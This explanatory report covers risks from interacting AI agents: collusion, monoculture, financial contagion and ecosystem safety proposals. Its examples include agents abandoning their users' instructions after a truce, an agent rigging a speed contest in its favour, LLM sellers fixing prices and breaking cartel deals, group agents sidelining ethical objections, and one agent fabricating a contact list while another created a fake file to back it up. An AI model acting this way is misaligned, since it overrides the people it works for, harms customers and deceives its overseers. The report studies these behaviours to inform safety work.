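Some truces also went against users' wishes. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest and keep the fastest version. The agent writing in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour it. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their instructions, which would have overruled two of the three users without their permission. Other groups asked a person to decide, which was safer, but the truce rate does not distinguish between these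 outcomes.

### Why high prices can last without an agreement

Sellers normally have incompatible goals, and customers benefit from this. The worry is that agents acting as sellers will stop competing. Economists study price competition with a model called Bertrand competition, in which sellers of an identical product set their prices at the same time and buyers choose the cheapest. Suppose several shops pay $10 for an item and all charge $15. Any of them can charge $14.99 and take every customer. The others then have the same incentive to undercut that price, and so on, until the price falls to $10.

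That reasoning applies when the sellers meet once. If they meet repeatedly, each has to weigh the gain from undercutting today against the price war that may follow. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, work through the simplest case. Suppose that *n* sellers share the monopoly profit *Π* equally in every round. Each values a dollar in the next round at *δ* dollars today, where *δ*, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A seller that keeps the price high earns

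(*Π*/*n*) × (1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = *Π* / [*n*(1 − *δ*)]

A seller that undercuts the others slightly earns almost all of *Π* once. If the others respond by cutting their prices to cost for good, it then earns nothing. Keeping the price high is therefore at least as profitable if

*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. It rises with the number of sellers because each seller's share of the high-price profit shrinks while the gain from taking the whole market grows.

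These thresholds are easy to meet in practice. If *δ* reflects only the interest rate, three sellers can sustain the monopoly price at any rate up to 50% per round, and eight can do so at up to about 14%. A business that changes its prices daily faces an interest rate far below 1% per round. Impatience is therefore unlikely to prevent collusion even among eight sellers, provided they can see one another's prices and respond quickly.

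The condition shows that sellers can sustain high prices, but not that they will reach them. They first have to settle on a price, and Ivaldi and colleagues note that this is harder when there are more sellers. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without an explicit agreement. It need not involve any communication, and the law may not treat it as collusion.

### How the agents fixed prices

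Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand market, where each paid the same wholesale price of 10 and was told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent told the others that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had used the channel to agree explicitly on minimum prices.

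Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see a public board with everyone's prices, and they matched one another to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weak evidence by themselves. Sellers in perfect competition would also post identical prices, at or just above 10, and copies of one model might choose the same number because they reason alike. The gap between price and cost would be better evidence, but Anthropic doesn't report it. It also doesn't report results separately for three and eight sellers, so readers can't tell whether collusion became harder with more sellers, as the condition predicts.

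Other research makes Anthropic's interpretation plausible. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs could arrive at high prices using only their own record of profits. The programs learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. Similarly, in the German petrol data, margins in markets with two stations rose when both adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

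The older programs needed long training, which made some economists doubt that firms would use them. Language models don't need it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices in a market with slightly different products. The instructions were to seek long-term profit and did not mention collusion. The agents couldn't exchange messages and had no information that the competitor was a computer program. Prices still rose quickly above the competitive level. When the instructions emphasised long-term profit a second time, profits came close to those of a monopoly. When the instructions mentioned that lower prices could increase sales, prices were lower but remained above the competitive level.

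Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents set high prices. They rewound a simulation and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another run. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which is evidence that fear of a price war helped cause the high prices. The main results held for GPT-5.2, a much newer model than the one in the original experiments.

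But collusion depends on who the sellers are. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran similar markets with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, varying the number of sellers and how much they differed.

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two agents focused on long-term profit | 22% |
| One focused on long-term profit, one on short-term profit | 10% |
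| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One agent and one simple learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three agents focused on long-term profit | 36% |
| Four such agents | 11% |
| Five such agents | 3% |

Collusion weakened when the sellers had different goals or data, but not when their models differed in size. In that case, the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Prices rose when the number of sellers increased from two to three, which the simple theory does not predict, but collusion had nearly disappeared with five sellers.

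The result from Keppo and colleagues seems to conflict with Anthropic's report of collusion among three to eight agents. One likely reason is that Anthropic's sellers had a private channel, so they didn't have to guess what price the others wanted, while the agents in the other study had no channel. The models and products also differed. Anthropic does not report prices for each group size, so the two studies don't establish how many sellers are too many to collude without communicating.

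*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market with two sellers of identical products, the closest match to Anthropic's market. Older learning algorithms usually priced competitively there. Of the 21 pairings that excluded one exceptional algorithm, 20 ended near the competitive price after ten million rounds.

With language models, the result depended on how the agent was set up. Agents that chose one price each round after reading the raw record of recent prices, including the rival's, kept prices high. Agents that received a summary of past results and set probabilities for a range of prices every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. Bichler and colleagues suggest that the raw record makes it easy for agents to see and maintain a convention of high prices. Anthropic's public board showed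 agents the same kind of information, so closing the private channel probably would not stop collusion. An auditor who examined only the model and its instructions could also approve a system that keeps prices high.

### Cartels in a simulated vending business

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, agents also order stock, negotiate and sometimes break their promises, as real sellers do. They run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and can email each other.

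According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena's early results. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models did. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* shows that this improvement didn't last, since Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

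The cartels were not always stable. In a July 2026 test with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the machines stood on a busy San Francisco street and the agents emailed one another under pseudonyms. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost the agents $1.50 a bottle. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

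This is the undercutting that the Bertrand condition describes. If all buyers chose the cheapest machine, Sol would triple its sales by giving up one cent of its 65-cent margin, almost tripling its profit until the others responded. Customers saved only one cent, so a cartel can break down without the market becoming competitive. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, at $11,182.

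The Arena's prompt probably made agents more ruthless. *Andon Labs*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, quotes instructions that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. Arena results therefore can't be used to estimate how often a shop's pricing agent would collude. But collusion doesn't require such a threat, since Anthropic's agents and those of Fish and colleagues colluded when told only to make a profit.

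Agents can also distort a market as buyers. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market released in November 2025, agents shopped for customers and negotiated with agents representing businesses. The buying agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better product. This bias is a weakness of individual buyers rather than collusion, but sellers could learn to exploit it together. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which shopping platforms and sellers independently learned complementary ways to exploit shopping agents' biases, which harmed customers without any agreement between the platforms and sellers.

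### Whether better models make better groups

Anthropic concludes that neither greater intelligence nor the good behaviour of individual agents produces coordination by itself. Its results only partly support this. Mythos 5 did best at spotting a liar, using hidden facts and reaching a truce. But Sonnet 5 shared code better than Mythos Preview, and Mythos-class models often used force before they made peace. Anthropic does not break down the conformity and pricing results by model, so they can't show whether newer models did better.

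Nearly all the agents were copies of Claude in artificial settings. The pricing studies with GPT and DeepSeek models show that collusion is not limited to Anthropic's models, but no similar studies check the sabotage or hidden-profile results. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less uniformly, because they will have different backgrounds and come from different companies. That may reduce conformity, but it could also make conflicts harder to resolve, since Mythos 5's truces were always between copies of the same model.

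Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of better models more directly in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. The lead authors work at Anthropic, so this is not independent confirmation, but the study compares a group with a single agent running the same model, which most of the August experiments did not do. It covers two software projects and ten consulting assignments based on cases in which US agencies accused companies of breaking the law. In one assignment, a bank wanted to increase its profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans.

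Groups of Claude Opus 4.1 agents served the client's business goals better than single agents did but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. Human raters who didn't know which system had written a proposal gave the groups' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents' proposals. Single agents refused more assignments, but refusals explained only about 22% of the gap in the automated scores.

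Two mechanisms stood out in the transcripts. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and the agents that received them, such as those preparing financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. When agents with a broader view raised concerns, other agents ignored them and stopped copying them on emails. As in the hidden-profile task, the group went ahead without using important information that a member had. Changing the size and structure of the organisation had little effect on the gap across 90 variations.

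With Opus 4.5, a newer model, the ethics gap between single agents and groups fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting assignments, and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a software project to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The gap stayed at 0.14 in the other software project, a news recommender that could gain readers by promoting false stories, because single agents and groups improved by about the same amount. A developer that tested only single agents on that project would have seen the improvement and missed the gap.

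Shen and colleagues found little or no gap with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. The GPT-4.1 result is less reassuring than it sounds because its single agents already scored low for ethics. GPT-5-mini's groups had trouble sending emails in the right format, so they were a poor test of how a working organisation behaves.

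## Many deployments that rely on the same few models

Companies that rely on the same AI model can fail together even if their systems never exchange a message. Researchers call this reliance on one system *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting one crop, which a single disease can wipe out. Banks and traders are the main worry, because one firm's failure in finance quickly causes problems for others.

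### When a better algorithm makes decisions worse

The usual argument against monoculture is that a shared algorithm works well most of the time but occasionally fails badly. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can also cause harm when it is working normally. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

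Suppose there are three candidates, two equally good and one unsuitable. A recruiter ranks the unsuitable candidate first 20% of the time, second 30% and last 50%. An algorithm ranks that candidate first 10% of the time, second 40% and last 50%. A firm with no competitor would cut its risk of a bad hire from 20% to 10% by switching from the recruiter to the algorithm. With two firms, each firm's risk also depends on what the other does.

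| A firm's risk of hiring the unsuitable candidate | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| It uses its own recruiter | 24% | 25.75% |
| It uses the algorithm | 17% | 25% |

If both firms use the algorithm, one of them makes a bad hire whenever the algorithm ranks the unsuitable candidate first or second. This happens 50% of the time, or 25% for each firm. If both use recruiters, the firm that hires first makes a bad hire 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, the second firm's recruiter chooses between a good candidate and the unsuitable one, and gets it wrong 35% of the time. The chance that one of the firms makes a bad hire is therefore 20% + 80% × 35%, or 48%, which is 24% for each firm.

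Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had. The second firm to hire chooses from the same ranking with the top candidate removed, so any mistakes further down remain, whereas a second recruiter would have assessed the candidates independently.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under two fairly mild conditions, however good the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect. A much better algorithm still helps. If the one in the example ranked the unsuitable candidate last 60% of the time, the total risk would fall to 40%. The loss may also be small, as it is in the example. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a hiring market where firms share advice, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk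 to overall welfare. The theorem matters more for testing, because a trial at one firm would have found that the algorithm halved bad hires and missed the combined loss.

### Different models, same mistakes

Buying from a second supplier protects against one model's mistakes only if the second model makes different ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from more than 350 language models. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Including all questions would have made two accurate models appear similar just because both were usually right.

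On a Stanford University leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice among them would have given 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choice. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

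Models from the same developer or with the same basic architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers. A company that replaces two models with more accurate ones may therefore see fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors will be common to both models.

Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who had never met would also agree on wrong answers more often than chance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, and they did not compare the models with people. The figures show that the models' errors overlap, but not how much of the overlap comes from shared training data or design.

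When a company uses one model to check another, errors that both models make can go undetected, whatever their cause. On the Stanford questions, comparing two models' answers would have missed 60% of the cases in which both were wrong. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. METR had a related concern when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate an attack that the same model had taken part in.

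The study then simulated hiring with real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. But 20 perfect recruiters would all have picked the same quarter and shut out 75%, so a high exclusion rate could arise because firms share a prejudice or because they all judge applicants correctly.

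A second simulation, in which each firm could hire only one person, is more informative. Among the markets that used language models, the strongest applicants, as rated by people, did worst when every firm used the same randomly chosen model and best when firms used the latest models from five companies. Those latest models shared more errors than a random selection did, but their accuracy mattered more than variety. Applicants who found a job were also more likely to get one they preferred when all firms used a single model, because the same people received several offers and could choose. The newest models in this test date from 2024.

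### The flash crash

In financial markets, automated systems can affect one another through prices alone. The best-known example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

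Investors were already nervous about European government debt. That afternoon, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster, even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

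In one 14-second period, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied, and the market began to recover.

The selling program followed its instructions, and in a calm market the 9% rule would have kept its sales small. The rule became dangerous because other programs inflated the number it relied on. The programs differed from one another, but they reacted to the same few signals, and each reaction changed the signals for the rest. Buying from different suppliers would therefore not have prevented the crash.

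An agent based on a language model might detect that high trading volume did not mean real demand, which a fixed rule could not do. But its behaviour is harder to predict, and if many agents interpret the same news the same way, they could all sell before any warning sign appears in prices.

### What financial authorities expect

The second possibility is a form of *herding*, in which many investors make the same trade at once. The Bank of England, which oversees Britain's financial stability, has become more concerned about herding. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that AI in markets posed no systemic risk for the moment (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (the ease of finding a buyer or seller) (Jakubowski, 2026,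 *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

In June 2026, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden went further, saying that existing frameworks did not contemplate autonomous agents and that a person could not realistically check every action, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. In the speech, *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden cited that spring's advances in models that find security flaws as a surprise, and said more surprises might follow. The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* added that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics".

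These warnings are mostly about what could happen. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee still sees limited use of agents in systemically important functions. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people controlled. 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey counts firms, so it doesn't show how much money the agents control, and a few large trading firms could matter more than hundreds of small lenders.

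The committee also sees a risk outside trading. If customers' agents can move savings automatically, deposits could leave a troubled bank faster than the bank or its regulators can respond. Suppose 100,000 customers each tell an agent to move their money if their bank looks unsafe. Each agent that acts on a worrying headline is following its customer's instructions, but together their withdrawals can cause the bank to fail. This could happen even if the agents use different models, because those models could easily agree that the headline was worrying.

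International bodies give similar warnings. The International Monetary Fund, in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, suggested that regulators and exchanges consider new circuit breakers, which pause trading after sharp price moves, for crashes that AI trading might cause. According to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026), the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created after the 2008 crisis, called on financial institutions in June 2026 to create safeguards against AI-related risks. It has also drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, on topics such as testing and incident management.

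In August, Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, warned of the risks from the most advanced AI. He put cyberattacks first and asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026). Bailey chairs the FSB and is also governor of the Bank of England, which contributed to the 12 practices, so the agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence than if they had reached their conclusions separately.

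### Testing a whole financial system

A *system-wide* stress test examines what many institutions would do in a given shock and whether their plans are compatible, rather than only whether one bank could survive. The Bank of England's first, which ended in 2024, involved about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms. The Bank described a severe ten-day market shock, and each firm reported what it would buy, sell or borrow. The Bank combined the answers, worked out the effects on the markets and asked the firms for a second round of responses.

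Suppose ten funds each plan to raise £1 billion in a crisis by selling bonds, but the dealers who normally buy such bonds would take only £4 billion in total. The other £6 billion of planned sales would have no buyer. Testing each fund separately would not reveal this shortfall, because any one fund could easily sell £1 billion of bonds.

In principle, the same method could show whether AI agents would all sell at once. So far, the authorities either have given AI other roles in their exercises or have no results to report.

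| Exercise | Role of AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Second system-wide test, on private markets | AI companies lose value and AI development is held back | Due to finish in 2027 |
| Next system-wide test | AI-driven turmoil is one option | Undecided in October 2026 |
| Operational resilience stress test | Advanced AI adds to cyber threats | Planned for 2027 |
| Project Logos | Language models manage portfolios in a simulated market | Under way |

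Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) describes the first two exercises and relies on unnamed sources for its discussion of the next test. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports the third, along with plans for an exercise on how authorities would coordinate during simultaneous cyber incidents. AI is an asset that loses value in the first exercise and a weapon in the third, and neither exercise has AI agents acting as traders.

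Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach and demanded stress tests specific to AI. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the accusation but agreed that such tests were valuable. The letter also described work with other countries to find out when trading agents might herd and whether different objectives could make herding less likely.

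The simulation in the table is part of that effort. In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced *Project Logos*, a collaboration with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project's researchers will give the same investment decisions to language-model agents and to programs with fixed rules. BIS lists five aims, including finding what makes agents' decisions correlated, whether they amplify stress, and which interventions change their behaviour. It has published no findings from the project.

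To get useful results, the researchers will need to compare markets in which every agent runs on the same model with markets that mix models from different developers. If both herd equally, requiring banks to use several suppliers would do little for market stability. The comparison with rule-based programs also matters, because the 2010 crash happened without language models. If the experiment tested only language-model agents and found herding, it could not show that they were worse than the programs they would replace.

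In real system-wide tests, firms now report what their managers expect to do. To include agents, a firm that lets them trade would instead have to run them on the scenario, then run them again after learning what other firms' agents had done. Managers' predictions would be a poor substitute, because the test is meant to find behaviour that managers may not expect.

Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported in July that the Bank was looking at ways to switch off trading systems in an emergency. This could stop a wave of selling, but it could also remove buyers. If half the firms willing to buy in a falling market rely on agents, switching off every agent could make the fall worse. The pause in 2010 avoided this problem by stopping all trading in the contract, so that buyers and sellers returned together.

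### Shared suppliers

According to the trade association UK Finance, the Bank of England is concerned that a security breach or a precautionary shutdown at a shared provider could disrupt many firms. A provider that discovers a dangerous flaw may therefore have to choose between leaving the flaw in place and cutting off its customers.

A failure shared by many deployments can have an ordinary cause. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services failed or ran badly for more than four hours. In its post-mortem, OpenAI traced the failure to new monitoring software that overloaded the systems managing its server clusters. The company had tested the software on a cluster too small to trigger the overload. Businesses that had built products on OpenAI's models lost service for the same reason, however carefully they had tested those products.

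To address this risk in Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party", which lets financial regulators oversee the services it provides to the sector. The rules have existed since November 2024, but by April 2026 the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. The Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud companies designated by the end of the year. UK Finance notes that the Bank of England also expects important suppliers outside the regime to be resilient.

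Models with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, create a different kind of dependence. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of such models from China. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the report's examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairmen call the trend a security risk, warn that removing the models later would take years, and want to keep them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

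A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers does not lose service when the developer has an outage, and nobody can withdraw its copy. But every copy contains the same flaws, including any that someone planted deliberately, and the developer cannot repair them remotely. The chairmen also recommend building up American open models. That would address the worry about China, but the concentration would remain if most companies moved to the same American model.

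Failures can cluster without having a common cause. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

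The known connection to AI is indirect. Organisations are hurrying to fix security flaws that AI has found, and hurried fixes can break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such a fix.

Chance alone also produces clusters. If serious outages are independent and happen once a week on average, about one year in six will still include a week with five or more. Several outages close together are a reason to look for a common cause, but to show one, an investigator would need to find the component, supplier or change that the failures shared.

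### One strong model or many weaker ones

Relying on a few models also has advantages. The developer of a hosted model can protect every customer with a single fix. If those customers used many small models instead, each developer would have to fix its own, and some never would. A large developer can also afford better security. In the AgentWorm trials, some models resisted infection much better than others, so spreading agents across models just for variety would have left many of them easier to infect.

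But a faulty update can spread as widely and quickly as a repair, because both go out through the same channel. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start properly, and staff had to repair them by hand. Releasing an update to a small share of customers first reduces this danger, but it leaves the others exposed for longer to the flaw the update is meant to fix.

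Whether it is safer for firms to share one model or use different ones depends on how much worse it is for them to fail together. Suppose ten firms can share a model that fails on 0.1% of occasions, or use ten weaker models that each fail independently on 1%. The shared model causes a tenth as many failures overall, but all ten firms fail at once. It still does less harm on average unless a joint failure is more than 100 times as harmful as one firm failing alone. That is hard to imagine for software that drafts letters but possible for payments, because customers of a failed bank can turn to another only if the others still work.

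The calculation favors the weaker models because it assumes that errors are independent, and Kim and colleagues found that real models' errors are far from independent. Using different models protects more reliably against outages, provided that the suppliers do not depend on the same cloud company. A firm can get much of that protection by relying on one strong model and keeping a second ready. It would need to test the switch under realistic conditions, because in a large outage the first supplier's other customers would be trying to move to the same few alternatives.

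## Proposals to make the environment that agents share safer

Proposals for ecosystem-level safety aim to make shared places safer, such as the marketplaces, forums and tool libraries where a company's agents interact with agents that belong to others. This is difficult because often nobody is in charge of these places, and a company has far less control over them than over its own decisions, such as arranging a second model supplier.

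### Who can act

In their August 2026 study for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues of the Gradient Institute sort deployments into three tiers according to the rules that bind every agent involved. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents. In the second, several organisations accept shared rules, and in the third there is no common authority. A company can fix less by itself in each successive tier. A company that buys servers through agents could pass through all three.

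In the first tier, all the agents belong to the company. One takes requests from staff and passes them to another, which places the orders. A request for "more servers for the Sydney office" leaves out the specification and the budget, so the ordering agent guesses. The company can address this on its own by requiring a structured handoff, which is a form with required fields. If the budget field is empty, the ordering agent has to stop and ask. This is worth doing because miscoordination between agents caused about a third of the failures in multi-agent systems in one study cited by Reid and colleagues.

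In the second tier, the company's agent negotiates with suppliers' agents in an online marketplace. In Reid and colleagues' own example, a manager authorises the agent to spend $20,000, realises during several days of negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000, and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. The company could have made its agent check again before committing, but once the supplier has accepted the order, the company cannot cancel it alone. Only the marketplace can give every buyer a cooling-off period, because its rules bind both sides.

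A form also works less well between companies than within one. A delivery date of 03-07-2026 may mean 7 March to the buyer and 3 July to the supplier, and both agents would accept the form as complete. The marketplace therefore has to define what the entries mean as well as which fields the form contains.

In the third tier, the agent finds a product-comparison tool in a public directory. The tool may favour one seller or copy the data it receives, and no review board exists to remove it. The company can treat the tool's output as untrusted or limit its agent to approved tools. To check where a tool came from, the company needs the publisher to sign each release cryptographically and the directory to let agents verify the signature. A valid signature proves who published the tool and that nobody has altered it since, but the tool may still favour a seller or copy data.

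Such directories also contain a growing number of tools that people may never have read closely. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK AI Security Institute, which found that the share of agent tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

A company can change tiers without noticing. If a supplier replaces its sales staff with an agent, the system that the company tested with human salespeople now includes an agent it does not govern. Reid and colleagues warn that companies cannot force the other party to disclose such a change.

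The tiers help identify whom to ask for a remedy, but they are less useful for choosing one, because Reid and colleagues list possible controls without measuring how well each works or what it costs.

### Markets designed for agents

Most of these controls add rules to existing environments, but *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing the environments themselves. Its authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, expect agents to trade with one another faster than people can supervise. They call the resulting set of markets a "sandbox economy", although, unlike a software sandbox, it need not be closed off.

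Tomašev and colleagues describe an economy of AI agents by its origin and its permeability. It is intentional if people build it for a purpose, and emergent if it grows out of many separate decisions to use agents. Its permeability is how much it and the human economy affect each other. A sealed market that researchers build for experiments is intentional and impermeable. If nothing changes, Tomašev and colleagues expect an emergent and highly permeable economy, which in practice means agents taking part in the existing one. A crash among agents could then spread to everyone else.

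A completely sealed market would be useless, since agents have to book real hotels and buy real goods. Tomašev and colleagues therefore look for partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents. Suppose agents hold currency worth $1 billion, and the rules let owners exchange 1% of it for dollars each day. In a panic, at most $10 million could leave on the first day, which would give people time to react. But owners who needed their money would have to wait, and might prefer a market without the limit. No single company can impose a barrier on the whole economy, so it works only if most participants accept it.

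The currency would also help agents settle conflicting requests through auctions. Suppose two people want the last hotel room, which is worth 30 units to one and 50 to the other. If the second person's agent pays the first person's agent 40 units to withdraw its request, both people do better than if the first had taken the room. The first agent can spend the 40 units on something its user cares about more. This is fair only if users start with similar budgets, since otherwise the richer user may win every time.

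Equal budgets would not make the agents equally good at bargaining. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They expect agents to bargain far more often than people could ("high-frequency negotiation"), so a small advantage in each deal could add up to a large one.

Two further proposals are "mission economies", which would reward agents for work towards a public goal such as scientific research, and verifiable credentials, which let an agent prove a claim about itself. Both are still mostly at the design stage. With all these market designs, it is hard to find out how agents will respond to a rule before real money depends on it.

 

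*From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes simulated economies in which policymakers could introduce a tax, a borrowing limit or a new market rule and watch how simulated households, banks and investors adapt. The results would depend on whether the simulated agents behave like deployed ones.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), by several of the same Google DeepMind authors, extends the argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a single system that can do most intellectual work, but the paper considers the possibility that such abilities appear first in a group of specialised agents. As Reid and colleagues describe it, the group could become dangerous even if no member had crossed a threshold that would trigger extra safeguards. One proposed response is to map which agents influence which others and look for clusters that are gaining unusual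 abilities. A marketplace could do this for its own participants, but nobody can see enough of the open internet to do it there.

### Identity, records and other infrastructure

Nearly all these designs depend on knowing who owns an agent and what it has done. Some of the parts already work, mostly within a single organisation or payment network.

| Infrastructure | Working in 2026 | Still missing |
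|---|---|---|
| Identity | Company accounts for agents, technical standards for credentials, payment services that recognise agents | An issuer that most agents and websites trust |
| Records | Detailed logs within one organisation | Logs that investigators can join across organisations on the open internet |
| Reputation | Early registries | A system that resists fake identities and inflated praise |
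| Liability | Contracts and marketplace dispute procedures | A settled answer when no one agent caused the harm or nobody can find its principal |
| Incident reports | Public databases of known harms | Routine sharing of failures that companies discover internally |
| Emergency stops | Limits on one platform | Authority and procedures to stop activity across platforms |

An agent's identity has to distinguish it from other copies of the same model and link it to a principal. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, does part of this for purchases by letting the shop and the banks involved see that an agent, rather than the cardholder, made the payment. Outside such networks, the technical standards are mature, but a credential is only as trustworthy as its issuer. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing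 free security certificates automatically. No equivalent exists for agents. Shapira and colleagues note that the US standards institute NIST made agent identity a priority in February 2026.

Withdrawing a credential is also hard, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check it. Current systems use credentials that expire quickly, which is inconvenient for agents that run for months.

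Records of who told whom what would help investigators trace a failure to its source. Taint tracing labels each piece of information with its origin and keeps the label as the information moves between agents. Within one platform, this resembles the tracing that Microsoft Research proposed. When agents from different companies interact, each company would sign its own agents' records so that it could not change them later without detection, though a signature would not prove that the original record was true.

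An incident in AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, illustrates what such labels could do. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked a Claude agent to find the list, the Claude agent created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days looking for it. A label would have shown that the file had no source. But the agents also ignored people who repeatedly told them there was no list, so they might have ignored the label too.

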